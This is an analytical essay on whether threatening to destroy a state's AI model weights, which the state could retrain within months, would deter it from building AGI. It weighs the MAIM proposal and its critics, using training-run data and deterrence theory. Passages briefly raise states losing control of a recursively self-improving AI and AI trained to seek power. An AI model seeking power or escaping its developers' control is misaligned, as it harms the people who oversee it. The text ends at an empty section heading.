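# Whether Setbacks of Months Can Deter a State from Building AGI

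## Model weights, rebuild time and deterrence by sabotage

Applied to artificial intelligence, deterrence by sabotage means discouraging a rival state from building very advanced AI by threatening to damage the project. The idea became a serious topic in security debates in March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper focuses on artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state could make the same threat against work on the earlier stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at most of those tasks.

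A saboteur could damage an AI project's chips, buildings, power lines or trained model. Destroying the model need not kill anyone or demolish anything. But a state that still has its chips, data, staff and methods can train another, perhaps within months, so it is unclear how much the threat of losing a model would influence its leaders. In this section, the target is the state whose project is under threat, and the attacker is the state making the threat.

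### Weights, checkpoints and backups

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. To train a model, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, and a procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. The weights contain what the model has learned, and they are stored on disks as files that anyone with access can copy.

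Training runs use so many machines that failures are frequent, so developers save the state of the run at intervals. Each saved state is called a checkpoint. When a machine fails, training returns to the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery from such failures, reports that recovery took 88 seconds even with existing techniques for speeding it up. Restarting and loading the checkpoint took 35 seconds, and redoing lost work took 53. At the failure rate the paper projects, such pauses would take up roughly a tenth of the running time.

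Training also leaves behind older checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, unless someone deletes them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a training run on 504 chips, counted 523 checkpoint saves in 55 days, or one every two and a half hours on average. The accumulated files were the main reason the run's storage filled up. This run was small compared with those of the most advanced developers.

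To cause a long delay, an attacker must destroy a model's older checkpoints as well as the newest one. If last week's checkpoint survives, the target loses only about a week of computing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point about tampering with a model during training. Developers watch the model's performance closely and can go back to the last good version even if they notice the damage late.

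A state that steals model weights gains a model, while the owner keeps its own copy. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney judge in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Destroying the weights gives the attacker no model and narrows the gap only by setting the target back. It is also harder in one respect, because a saboteur has to reach every copy, including any kept offline, while a thief needs only one.

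A state could instead destroy the target's chips. A frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of them, and without them it cannot retrain an old model or train a new one. But destroying chips on a large scale probably means striking data centres on another state's territory, which is much closer to open war than deleting files is.

### Days, months or longer

How long the target needs to regain the capability it had, its rebuild delay, depends on what the attack leaves standing.

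If an intact backup survives, the target can probably recover in days. This is a rough judgement, because the measured recovery times, such as those in *Leto*, are for broken machines. After an attack, staff would also have to work out how the intruder got in and make sure the backup was clean.

If the target state loses every usable copy of the weights but keeps its methods, data, staff and chips, it has to train the model again. It already knows that the model can be built and roughly how to build it. Retraining delays it by months, and the dispute over deterrence centers on this case.

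If the target has also lost its chips, it must first replace them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the sabotage proposal, say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A far more extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above a country, which would wreck electronics across a wide area. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, reckons that this would set the country's AI development back by years.

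The estimate of "months" in the middle case is based on the length of training runs. In 2024, large runs often took up to about 90 days. In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (2025), Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI estimated from 38 leading models that training time had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. At that rate, a 90-day run in 2024 would grow to about four months in 2025 and nearly six in 2026.

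Epoch AI also estimated that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date must decide when to start. An early start gives more computing time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If progress raises the productivity of computing at a continuous rate g per year, a run that starts L years before the deadline achieves an amount of effective computing proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's median inputs are a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms and a 1.35-fold yearly gain from cheaper hardware. These give g = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, so the best L is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

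The 90% interval for that ceiling runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and the length of a training run is only a proxy for rebuild time. A target might be quicker when repeating work it has already done, but the testing and refinement that follow the main run would add time. The evidence therefore supports an estimate little more precise than "some months".

### Whether a state has done it

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a state destroying a frontier AI developer's model weights. The closest reported event involves ransomware, malicious software normally used to extort money. In *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, Mascellino (2026) reported in July that a campaign named JadePuffer had deployed a program built to destroy AI model files. Some attackers therefore already consider model files worth targeting, but this falls far short of a state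 destroying a leading laboratory's work.

Not much follows from the lack of a public case, since both sides of a covert attack can have reasons to keep quiet. Much of the history of sabotage between states is probably classified, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda also from MIRI. The precedents they list come from weapons programmes: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's.

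### Deterrence, denial, punishment and compellence

To deter someone is to dissuade them from doing something they have not yet done. MIRI's essay, which draws on the defence analyst Michael Mazarr, lists what a deterrent threat between states requires. There must be a line that the other side has to cross to commit the unwanted act, and the deterring state must be able to communicate that line and detect when someone crosses it. The threat must be believable, which requires both the means and the will to carry it out. The threatened harm must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side must care about what it stands to lose and gain.

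Threats can deter in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes an act likely to fail, as a good lock makes a bicycle hard to steal. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act. A passenger fined for travelling without a ticket still reaches the next town, but may be worse off for having gone. Between states, arming a threatened ally is denial, and imposing economic sanctions on an aggressor is punishment.

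Suppose success is worth V to a state, the chance of success is p, and trying costs c. The state goes ahead if pV is greater than c. Denial lowers p, and punishment raises c. Destroying a model's weights is meant as denial, but the project can still succeed if the state can train the model again. The loss lowers p or V only if something important happens during the rebuild, such as a rival catching up or the attacker striking again. Otherwise, it adds the price of some months of computing to c, which may be small compared with V.

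MIRI reports that strategists often regard denial as more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate, but that it may be too weak a threat unless it makes failure almost certain.

Compellence is the use of threats or harm to make someone stop what they are already doing, or do something they have so far refused to do. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word in the 1960s. An example is a resident threatening to call the police unless the party next door turns the music off. Compellence tends to be harder than deterrence because the state that yields has to change course publicly after spending money and staking reputations on the old one, whereas a deterred state does nothing and can say that it never meant to act. The state making the demand must also set a deadline, keep up the pressure until the other side gives way, and persuade the other side that the pressure will then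 end.

A threat against an AI project already under way looks more like compellence than deterrence, because the target would have to stop something rather than refrain from starting it. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as preemption and contrast it with the retaliation on which nuclear deterrence rests. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development, which was also already under way.

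Part of the threat can still be deterrence in the strict sense. If the attacker objects only to a step that the target has not yet taken, the target can comply by never taking it. But once the attacker has destroyed a model, its remaining task is to keep the target from resuming the work it was doing before the attack, which is compellence again.

### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had already argued for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MAIM does not need a treaty to begin, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to threaten one another's projects out of self-interest. They want to make those threats more orderly.

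The fear behind deterrence by sabotage is that the first state with ASI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist it effectively. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. They think the most likely route is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the AI research and each generation builds the next. A modest lead could then grow very quickly into an enormous one. Rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour, and they would also fear that the state running the recursion might lose control of what it had built.

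Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that such a shift in power may not be technically possible, but that the risk of extreme preventive action against the United States could still rise if its adversaries saw American AI as a severe enough threat.

Under MAIM, the possible responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough. Tampering with weights belongs with covert sabotage, one step above espionage. Barnett and Scher also list cyberattacks and the corruption of models before the destruction of data centres, which they reserve for more extreme cases, and Delaney's list of six measures starts with cyberattacks on training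 runs and ends with nuclear detonations. A threat against weights is therefore among the more credible, since carrying it out risks less than a missile strike would, but it is also among the less painful for the target.

Besides sabotage, the proposal calls for states to discuss which activities would provoke an attack, avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, and eventually let others inspect their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja present all of this as a temporary measure, to last some years until states can agree on something they can verify.

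Delaney separates MAIM as a prediction from MAIM as a recommendation, and breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the target and China as the attacker for simplicity. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI, which Delaney thinks is about 70% likely. The second is that China will then carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months (about 60% if the first claim holds). The third is that the United States will respond by backing down rather than risk a world war (about 60% if the first two hold). Together, these estimates, which are one analyst's judgements, give roughly a one-in-four chance that all three claims hold. An attacker who destroys model weights could cause a delay of six months or so, as the second claim requires, and still fail at the third because the target rebuilds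 and carries on.

### The question and three answers

Would a credible threat to destroy every copy of a state's model weights deter it from building AGI if it could rebuild the model within months?

One view is that a setback of months would deter a state, because in a close race losing months is enough to spoil a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja come nearest to this view, though they also count on the threat of further escalation. A second view, given in MIRI's essay and supported by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is that a state with so much at stake would absorb the setback and continue. A third view is that a one-off attack would change little, and that only an attack that still works after the target has rebuilt and improved its defences would hold a rival back. Barnett and Scher raise the worry behind this view when they ask whether the available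 methods of sabotage might run out as each side learns to block them.

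## The case that a setback of months is enough

The claim that losing a few months would be enough to deter a state follows from Hendrycks and Khoja's premises, though they never state it. Most of those premises come from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Hendrycks and Khoja's later essay, which answers the paper's critics, is the better source for the argument, and Khoja thinks it perhaps argues for AI deterrence better than the paper did. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to expect that well-resourced sabotage would delay a project by at least some months, and he worries that such a delay wouldn't matter much.

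A setback of months could deter a state for two separate reasons. The lost months might themselves harm the state, because a rival gains ground while the state rebuilds. Or the attack might make its leaders fear that worse could follow. Hendrycks and Khoja use both reasons without separating them, but only the first depends on how long a rebuild takes.

### A gap in time and a gap in capability

The first reason starts from the idea that a state's security depends on how its AI compares with its rivals' AI. The clearest statement of this is in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, where two people defended the MAIM paper. One is almost certainly Hendrycks, because the commenter uses "we" when describing what the paper discusses and repeats word for word a sentence that MIRI quotes from one of Hendrycks's posts on X. The other concedes that part of the paper could have been clearer,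 which suggests some connection with it but isn't enough to identify them.

This second, unidentified commenter writes that whether a rival's AI gravely threatens a state's security depends on the gap between the two states, not on the level either has reached. If the United States and China could be confident of staying close together throughout, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other. But if development accelerates, a small gap in time may become a large gap in capability. The commenter therefore considers starting an intelligence recursion a bid for dominance, while other kinds of AI development may not be.

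Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take a similar view of relative capability, although their aim is to show that no state gains by racing. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels and doubt that a state at one level would dominate a state at the level just below. To dominate its competitors, a state might need to reach level 30 while they are still at level 15. If so, an attacker would only have to keep the target from getting far ahead, not stop its project.

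It is disputed whether anyone could get that far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China was only about six months behind the United States in early 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn even a lead that small into an overwhelming one. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the prospect of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They add that states cannot rest their security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

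Hendrycks and Khoja leave the last step unstated. If a temporary lead can become a lasting one, a state that suffers a temporary setback at the wrong moment can lose its chance at a lasting lead.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a recursion that speeds up research tenfold, enough to fit a decade of AI development into a year. Suppose that the target has a three-month lead over its rival and starts such a recursion in month 0. One month later, an attacker destroys every copy of the target's weights, and the target needs six months to get back to where it was. The table gives each state's progress since the point when a recursion becomes possible, measured in months of work at the old pace. The figures are illustrative.

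| | Target | Rival that starts its own recursion | Rival that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Month 1, just before the attack | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| Month 3 | rebuilding | 0 | 0 |
| Month 7, rebuild complete | 10 | 40 | 4 |

Without the attack, the target would have reached 70 by month 7, which is 30 months' worth of progress ahead of a rival running its own recursion. With the attack, it is 30 months' worth behind. In general, if the target's lead is L months, the rebuild delay is D months and recursion multiplies the pace of research by s, the target ends up s × (L − D) months' worth of progress ahead, which is negative when D is greater than L. Because s multiplies the delay as well as the lead, faster recursion makes even a short delay more damaging.

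Some estimates of the present gap support this argument. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, once put at 12 to 14 months, has narrowed to roughly two or three. If so, a rebuild lasting some months would take longer than the whole American lead. But the argument depends on a slightly different gap, the time between when one state can automate AI research and when the other can.

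The right-hand column of the table is a problem for the argument. If the rival keeps to the old pace, the target finishes rebuilding still six months' worth of progress ahead and again moving ten times as fast. It then needs about 18 days to match what the rival did in the six months it had to itself. So the lost time is ruinous only if the rival is ready to start a recursion of its own, which MAIM is supposed to prevent. A defender of the proposal could answer that the rival only has to be able to start one, because the target's leaders could not count on the rival's restraint after showing none themselves. That reply seems fair, but it limits the argument to close races. Russia, which Hendrycks and Khoja mention as a state with a weak domestic AI programme, could destroy an American model and still have no way of overtaking the United States while the Americans rebuilt.

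The example also depends on only one side losing time. The unidentified commenter sees no reason why sabotaging a rival's project would generally stop the rival from sabotaging the attacker's. If the target retaliates and also delays the attacker by six months, the two delays cancel out and the original three-month lead returns. A target that expected an even exchange would have little to fear from it.

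Destroying a model's weights during a recursion also takes away the target's AI researchers, because the model is doing the research. The target then has to rebuild with human researchers and whatever older models it has left. But it keeps any discoveries the model had already passed on, so it may rebuild with better methods than it had the first time. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

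### Closing the gap by theft

If the gap is what matters, an attacker can also narrow it by catching up. The unidentified commenter suggests that stealing weights is therefore arguably a kind of maiming attack, even though the owner loses nothing. In the example, a rival that copied the model in month 1 would catch up immediately. The target would have nothing to rebuild, so the time it needed for a rebuild would be irrelevant.

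Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give model theft as one of their main reasons for doubting that any state can get far enough ahead to dominate. They cite a five-level security scale whose top level means withstanding the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get them to four or five. A thief would still need the skill to run and improve the model.

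A state could also steal a copy of the model before destroying the original. It would then have the model to itself while the target rebuilt, and would make rapid progress in those months if AI were recursively improving itself. This is probably the most damaging form of a months-long setback. It also fits poorly with the aim of keeping the peace, since the attacker would end up holding the system whose existence prompted the attack.

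Theft also weakens the motive for sabotage. A state confident that it can steal whatever its rival builds has less to fear from falling behind, and so less reason to risk a destructive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to saying this when they write that Russia might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their best models.

### Time to bargain

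Delay could be useful even if the target kept its lead, because states could use the time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect wary rivals to accept a voluntary halt unless someone can detect violations and stop them. They also don't expect states to hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason. Knowing that their projects are vulnerable would give states that reason. Each side would want to see what the other was doing and would have something to offer in return. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest AI could help with the inspections, and states could also verify where AI chips are.

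In their conclusion, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states might eventually run a slow recursion together, under joint supervision and with an agreement on sharing the benefits. Sabotage would then have prevented a dangerous version of the project until a safer one was possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this part of the case qualified support. They think deterrence could delay work beyond the current frontier, and that researchers and governments could use the time to develop technical and social safeguards. They find it especially worth considering if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe was close or that an adversary was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But they don't believe it can halt AI permanently, because chips and algorithms would keep improving, and neither kind of progress depends on a huge data centre in one place. Eventually a developer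 could pass today's frontier without one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also unsure whether the extra time would make AI safer overall. It would allow more research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. But states in a deterrence contest would want AI that could hold off a powerful adversary, and building systems for that purpose could encourage those systems to seek power. States would train their AI to favour their own interests even without such a contest, so they leave open how much difference the contest would make.

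A few months is not much time for any of this. MAIM is meant to last for some years, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that legislation, public deliberation and institutional change are slow and that no one can speed them up at will. One attack on a model's weights would provide a small part of the time these processes need. To gain the rest, the attack would have to change the target's plans, or more attacks would have to follow.

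Extra time for negotiation benefits the attacker, and perhaps the world, which explains why a state might think sabotage worthwhile. But it can deter the target only if the target's leaders want a bargain too.

### Fear of what comes next

The rest of the case depends much less on how long rebuilding takes. Rehman and colleagues object that giving up a project is about as bad for a state as having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the target continues its project, and they describe what threats and limited attacks could still achieve against a hypothetical rival that pursues ASI whatever the consequences.

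An attacker could use a mild attack to show that it objects to the target's project, is willing to act, and may go further. Hendrycks and Khoja think that early attacks could make the attacker's position clear even after every other form of communication had failed. An attack that delayed the project by a week could send the same message as one that delayed it by six months, provided that the target's leaders believed something worse would follow.

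The state's leaders would also have to know who was behind the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state whoever the saboteur is. Sabotage does delay a project whoever carries it out, but it is much less effective as a warning when its source is unknown. If a project fails for no apparent reason, its leaders don't learn what they should stop doing, and they may take the failure for an accident.

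If states make clear when they would resort to more severe sabotage, a determined rival also has to protect itself, even if no attack ever comes. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that defending against all the present weaknesses of AI projects would take a lot of time and effort and make the projects less competitive. In a close race, this work could itself delay the target. But how much work and money defence takes depends on which attack the target is preparing for. Keeping another copy of the weights somewhere safe is cheap compared with protecting data centres from missiles. The threat of losing a model for some months would not, by itself, justify the more expensive precautions.

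The attacker would in turn learn from the target's response. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its project and dismisses demands for talks and transparency, even after limited attacks, its rivals will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. Those rivals could then justifiably consider what the essay calls "sober next steps". Hardening may not be such good evidence, though, because a state that meant no harm would also protect an expensive project from rivals who had threatened to wreck it.

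Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state would not in practice pursue dominance at all costs, because it would anticipate this whole response. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarizes the original paper, likewise suggests that the threat of intervention alone could be enough to deter a state. Neither conclusion depends on how long it takes to retrain a model. The target fears escalation, and losing its weights matters mainly as the first step.

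Fear of escalation can also restrain the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who took that seriously might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The unidentified commenter, though sympathetic to MAIM, accepts that a state could threaten all-out retaliation against anyone who sabotaged its project, and calls this plausible but destabilising. A state that believed its threat had worked might see a mild first attack as the most its rival dared to do.

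### Leaving the target a safer choice

A state can more easily comply with a threat if complying leaves it something worth having. Hendrycks and Khoja would threaten to sabotage projects that use especially risky methods, above all the intelligence recursion, in the hope that states would choose less risky ones. A state that complied could keep developing AI with people directing the research.

A smaller threat can therefore be enough. Suppose a recursion is worth R to the target, after costs, and the safer route is worth S. A threat would have to reduce the expected value of both routes to zero to make the target give up advanced AI altogether, but it only has to reduce the value of the recursion by more than R − S to make the target switch routes. If the recursion would reach ASI a year sooner than the safer route, and the target's leaders expected sabotage to delay it by six months, they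 would expect to lose half of that advantage.

R may also be lower than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a decisive advantage helps a state only if it keeps control of its AI, and that very fast, less cautious development makes losing control more likely. A government that took this danger seriously would have reason to avoid the recursion even with no rival threatening it. A modest setback might then be enough to deter it. Of the arguments for this position, this one gives a delay of months the best chance of changing a decision, because the delay doesn't have to outweigh everything a state hopes to gain from ASI.

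For this to work, the target has to know which route is forbidden. MIRI objects that AI systems take over AI research gradually, so a state could approach full recursion in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but deny that states need to specify an exact line in advance. They compare the problem to law, where a term like "reasonable" constrains behaviour without a precise definition. They think continuing talks between governments could make the line clearer as the technology develops.

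They also point to cyberattacks on infrastructure. American generals have indicated that the United States would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This is only weak evidence that vague threats can work, because rivals may have had other reasons for leaving the grid alone. It also doesn't show that the threat of delay can deter, because the threat here is nuclear retaliation, which is an extreme punishment.

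A target must also believe that its rival won't attack the safer route. If it expected the rival to sabotage any project that seemed to be doing well, it would gain nothing by avoiding the recursion.

### If projects become hard to attack

All of this assumes that an attacker can carry out some mild form of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is possible for now. They describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and say that the data centres are too large and give off too much heat for developers to put them underground easily.

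Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this may change. Governments may back the most advanced projects and insist on much higher security. Developers could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and could use AI to watch more closely for intruders. Mowshowitz similarly expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems do more of the work and the checking. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, a situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call "dangerously unstable". In their example, a state wrongly believes that its rival is training the most advanced AI so far in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The state might fire missiles at the building to uphold deterrence, and so risk a nuclear war.

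The danger could arise well before every project was secure. They say it would be enough if some states lacked the means of sabotage, or if their attacks did too little damage to a project that particularly worried them. They add that even the states most skilled at cyber operations have seldom caused severe, targeted damage, including in wartime.

Better security would weaken both reasons for thinking that a setback of months is enough. The target would no longer expect to lose those months, and its rivals could not warn it with a mild first attack. Limiting hardening, as MAIM proposes, would keep mild sabotage possible for longer. Threatening to attack a rival's large underground data centre before it is finished, as the unidentified commenter suggests, might do the same. But ordinary protection against spies and criminals also makes sabotage harder, and no government is likely to leave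 its most valuable AI poorly guarded for the sake of stability.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not conclude that states should give up on deterrence, because an unrestrained race to AGI would also raise the risk of nuclear war. They say they cannot determine whether deterrence or such a race is more dangerous, and they put more hope in international cooperation.

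## The case that a state would absorb the setback and continue

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a believable threat would stop a determined rival, because a state that gives up its AI project is certain to lose it, while one that continues risks sabotage but might finish. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the MAIM proposal, they write that halting would carry "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", since the state loses its programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote and answer this passage.

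Critics of MAIM also argue that the target may not believe the threat of attack, because a delay of some months is a small gain for an attacker risking war with a nuclear power.

### Why halting may cost as much as being attacked

Suppose a state's leaders compare what they would get from the project by halting it or continuing. They get nothing if they halt, or if they continue and a rival wrecks the project. If they continue and the attack fails or never comes, they get everything they hoped for. Continuing is therefore never worse than halting and may be much better. The leaders don't need to know how likely an attack is, as long as it isn't certain to succeed.

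This reasoning assumes that an attack would destroy the state's whole programme. The state has more reason to continue if an attack would do less damage. If it lost only the model weights, for example, it could train the model again and get AGI some months late. Halting for good would be worse for the state, since it would then never get AGI.

Being attacked is somewhat worse for the state than halting early, though. By the time an attack comes, the state may have spent billions that it would have saved by halting. The attack may also damage more than the project, or start a wider conflict.

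A bigger gap in the argument is that it considers only the target's own programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. Under that bargain, the target gives up its chance of dominance but has less reason to fear the rival's. That is better for the target than halting alone, and could be better than losing the weights and starting again while the rival keeps racing. But the bargain appeals to the target mainly because the rival would also hold back, rather than because of how long a rebuild would take.

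### Racing to finish before an attack

If a state would lose as much by halting as by being attacked, it has no reason to stop and may have a reason to speed up. In the 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. Reaching superintelligence would then end the danger of sabotage, so the target would want to get there sooner.

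A formal model of the race, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives a reason why waiting is so unattractive. It starts with a nuclear standoff in which a state is considering a first strike. The strike costs I to mount. With probability π it disarms the enemy and brings a gain of V. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage D. The state is indifferent between striking and waiting when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so it strikes only if V is greater than

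V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 102. The prize must exceed 910 if the chance is one in ten, and 10,000 if it is one in a hundred. When retaliation is nearly certain, hardly any prize is large enough, so each state can safely wait.

In the model's AGI race, waiting is dangerous because a state that waits may come second. If the winner's AGI does what the winner wants, the winner dominates the loser in every domain and the loser's payoff is close to zero. If the winner fails to align its AGI, the loser suffers the catastrophe too. A state that expects to get almost nothing for coming second will tolerate a lot of sabotage for a chance of coming first.

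The result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. Mazarr rejects that assumption, predicting in the same essay that superintelligence will come through many small steps, arrive in some fields long before others, and often take years to produce practical advantages. On that forecast, no single moment would let one state impose its will on the rest. But then there may also be no point after which a state is safe from attack, which makes the argument about a veto much weaker. The argument works better against people who expect a sudden leap, as MAIM's defenders do. If progress is gradual, a state gains less by racing and also loses less when sabotage delays it by some months.

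Two of the three RAND authors have since turned to making AI projects and society more resilient. Mazarr does so in the 2026 essay, and Karl Mueller does so with David Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

### Capability, potency and responsiveness

MIRI's essay, by David Abecassis, reaches a similar conclusion by testing MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, which Abecassis considers the proposal's main weakness, and one concerns the attacker's will to act. Whether a setback of months is enough depends mostly on the other three: how capable the attacker is, how potent the threat is compared with what the target stands to gain, and how responsive the target is to potential losses and gains.

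MAIM requires an attacker to be able to make a bid for an AI monopoly fail. Abecassis reviews the available methods and expects most of them to only slow it. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have. AI chips would be harder to damage this way, because different organisations run them at different sites and the equipment varies. Operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power before it spread. It would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with missiles. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects without stopping them.

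Destroying every copy of a model's weights would hurt the target, but it would not satisfy the condition, because the target could still bid for a monopoly later.

Abecassis thinks a delay alone would probably not be potent enough to deter a state that believed the stakes were as MAIM's supporters describe them, where the winner gains global dominance and the loser may be destroyed. Such a state would be extremely motivated, both by the prize and by the fear that its rival would take it.

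This is a judgement about relative size, made without figures. It is most convincing when the target can expect to win even after a delay. In a very close race, losing a few months to an attack could make the target lose. But halting alone would also let the rival win, so whether a close race gives the target more reason to halt depends on whether the rival would stop too.

Of the conditions Abecassis lists, responsiveness is the one MAIM is most likely to meet. Deterrence requires leaders to take consequences into account, though they don't have to be perfectly rational. States are often risk-averse, so leaders who thought sabotage would very probably ruin a huge investment or set off an escalating conflict might hold back even if the expected gain favoured going ahead. Abecassis accepts that this risk aversion could strengthen the case for MAIM.

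Risk aversion won't deter leaders much unless they fear total failure or war. If sabotage threatens only a delay, they would face higher costs and a later completion date, which cautious governments regularly accept in large weapons projects. They would also keep most of their investment, since it went into things that survive the attack.

Abecassis also gives reasons why leaders might take more risks than usual. Superintelligence would be unprecedented, and fear, ambition, domestic politics, a leader's psychology or the sense of a coming crisis could push them further. Private companies do most of the development, so a government can let the race continue by doing nothing, and it may fear that intervening would spoil its own side's chance of winning. A threat would have to persuade the government to act against its own companies.

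Leaders who don't know how fast AI will advance, or how well sabotage works, might become more careful, or they might assume the worst about their rival and decide that waiting is too dangerous. Abecassis doesn't expect either power to be content with the present balance, because China wants to equal or surpass the United States in science and technology, and the United States may want to use AI to defend Western values against a rising China.

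### From denial to punishment

MAIM begins as deterrence by denial. If sabotage can only delay a project, denial is too weak, and the attacker must also threaten some other harm. The higher steps of MAIM's escalation ladder include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and threatening those is deterrence by punishment. Abecassis expects this shift to make MAIM far more dangerous.

The need for inspections also supports this case. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would let states demand transparency from their rivals. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't threaten to attack when a rival crosses a line unless it can see the rival cross it. If it needs inspections to see that, it can't use the threat to get them. It could instead threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as ordinary AI projects or targets outside AI, but states have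 good reason to resist that sort of blackmail.

The first route to punishment depends directly on how long a rebuild would take. If it took ten years, an attacker might never need to threaten anything beyond sabotage. The second route would exist even if sabotage could destroy a project completely.

Abecassis doesn't reject deterrence altogether, but suggests using it earlier, when a state is making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals could monitor these activities more easily and would have a better chance of stopping them, though doing so would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. They would threaten the things a state needs to rebuild its models instead of the finished or half-finished models themselves.

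### Whether the reply rescues the delay

Hendrycks and Khoja answer both objections with the argument from the previous section, that limited attacks can warn the target of worse to come even if it carries on. The warning would be much the same if the target could rebuild its model in a day.

So most of the reply relies on the threat of escalation instead of the delay. This answers Rehman and colleagues, because their comparison holds only as long as the target can lose nothing worse than its programme. A state that expected the attacker to go further, and expected to lose much more as a result, would be better off halting.

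Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to Abecassis is weaker. Abecassis predicted that the threat would have to become one of punishment, and the escalating interventions and unspecified "sober next steps" in their reply look a lot like punishment. They would dispute that this is destabilising, because they think states that fear a rival's ASI will escalate anyway and that it is safer if everyone knows the steps in advance. They may be right, but then the target's decision depends on whether it believes the attacker will take those steps.

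### Risking war for a few months

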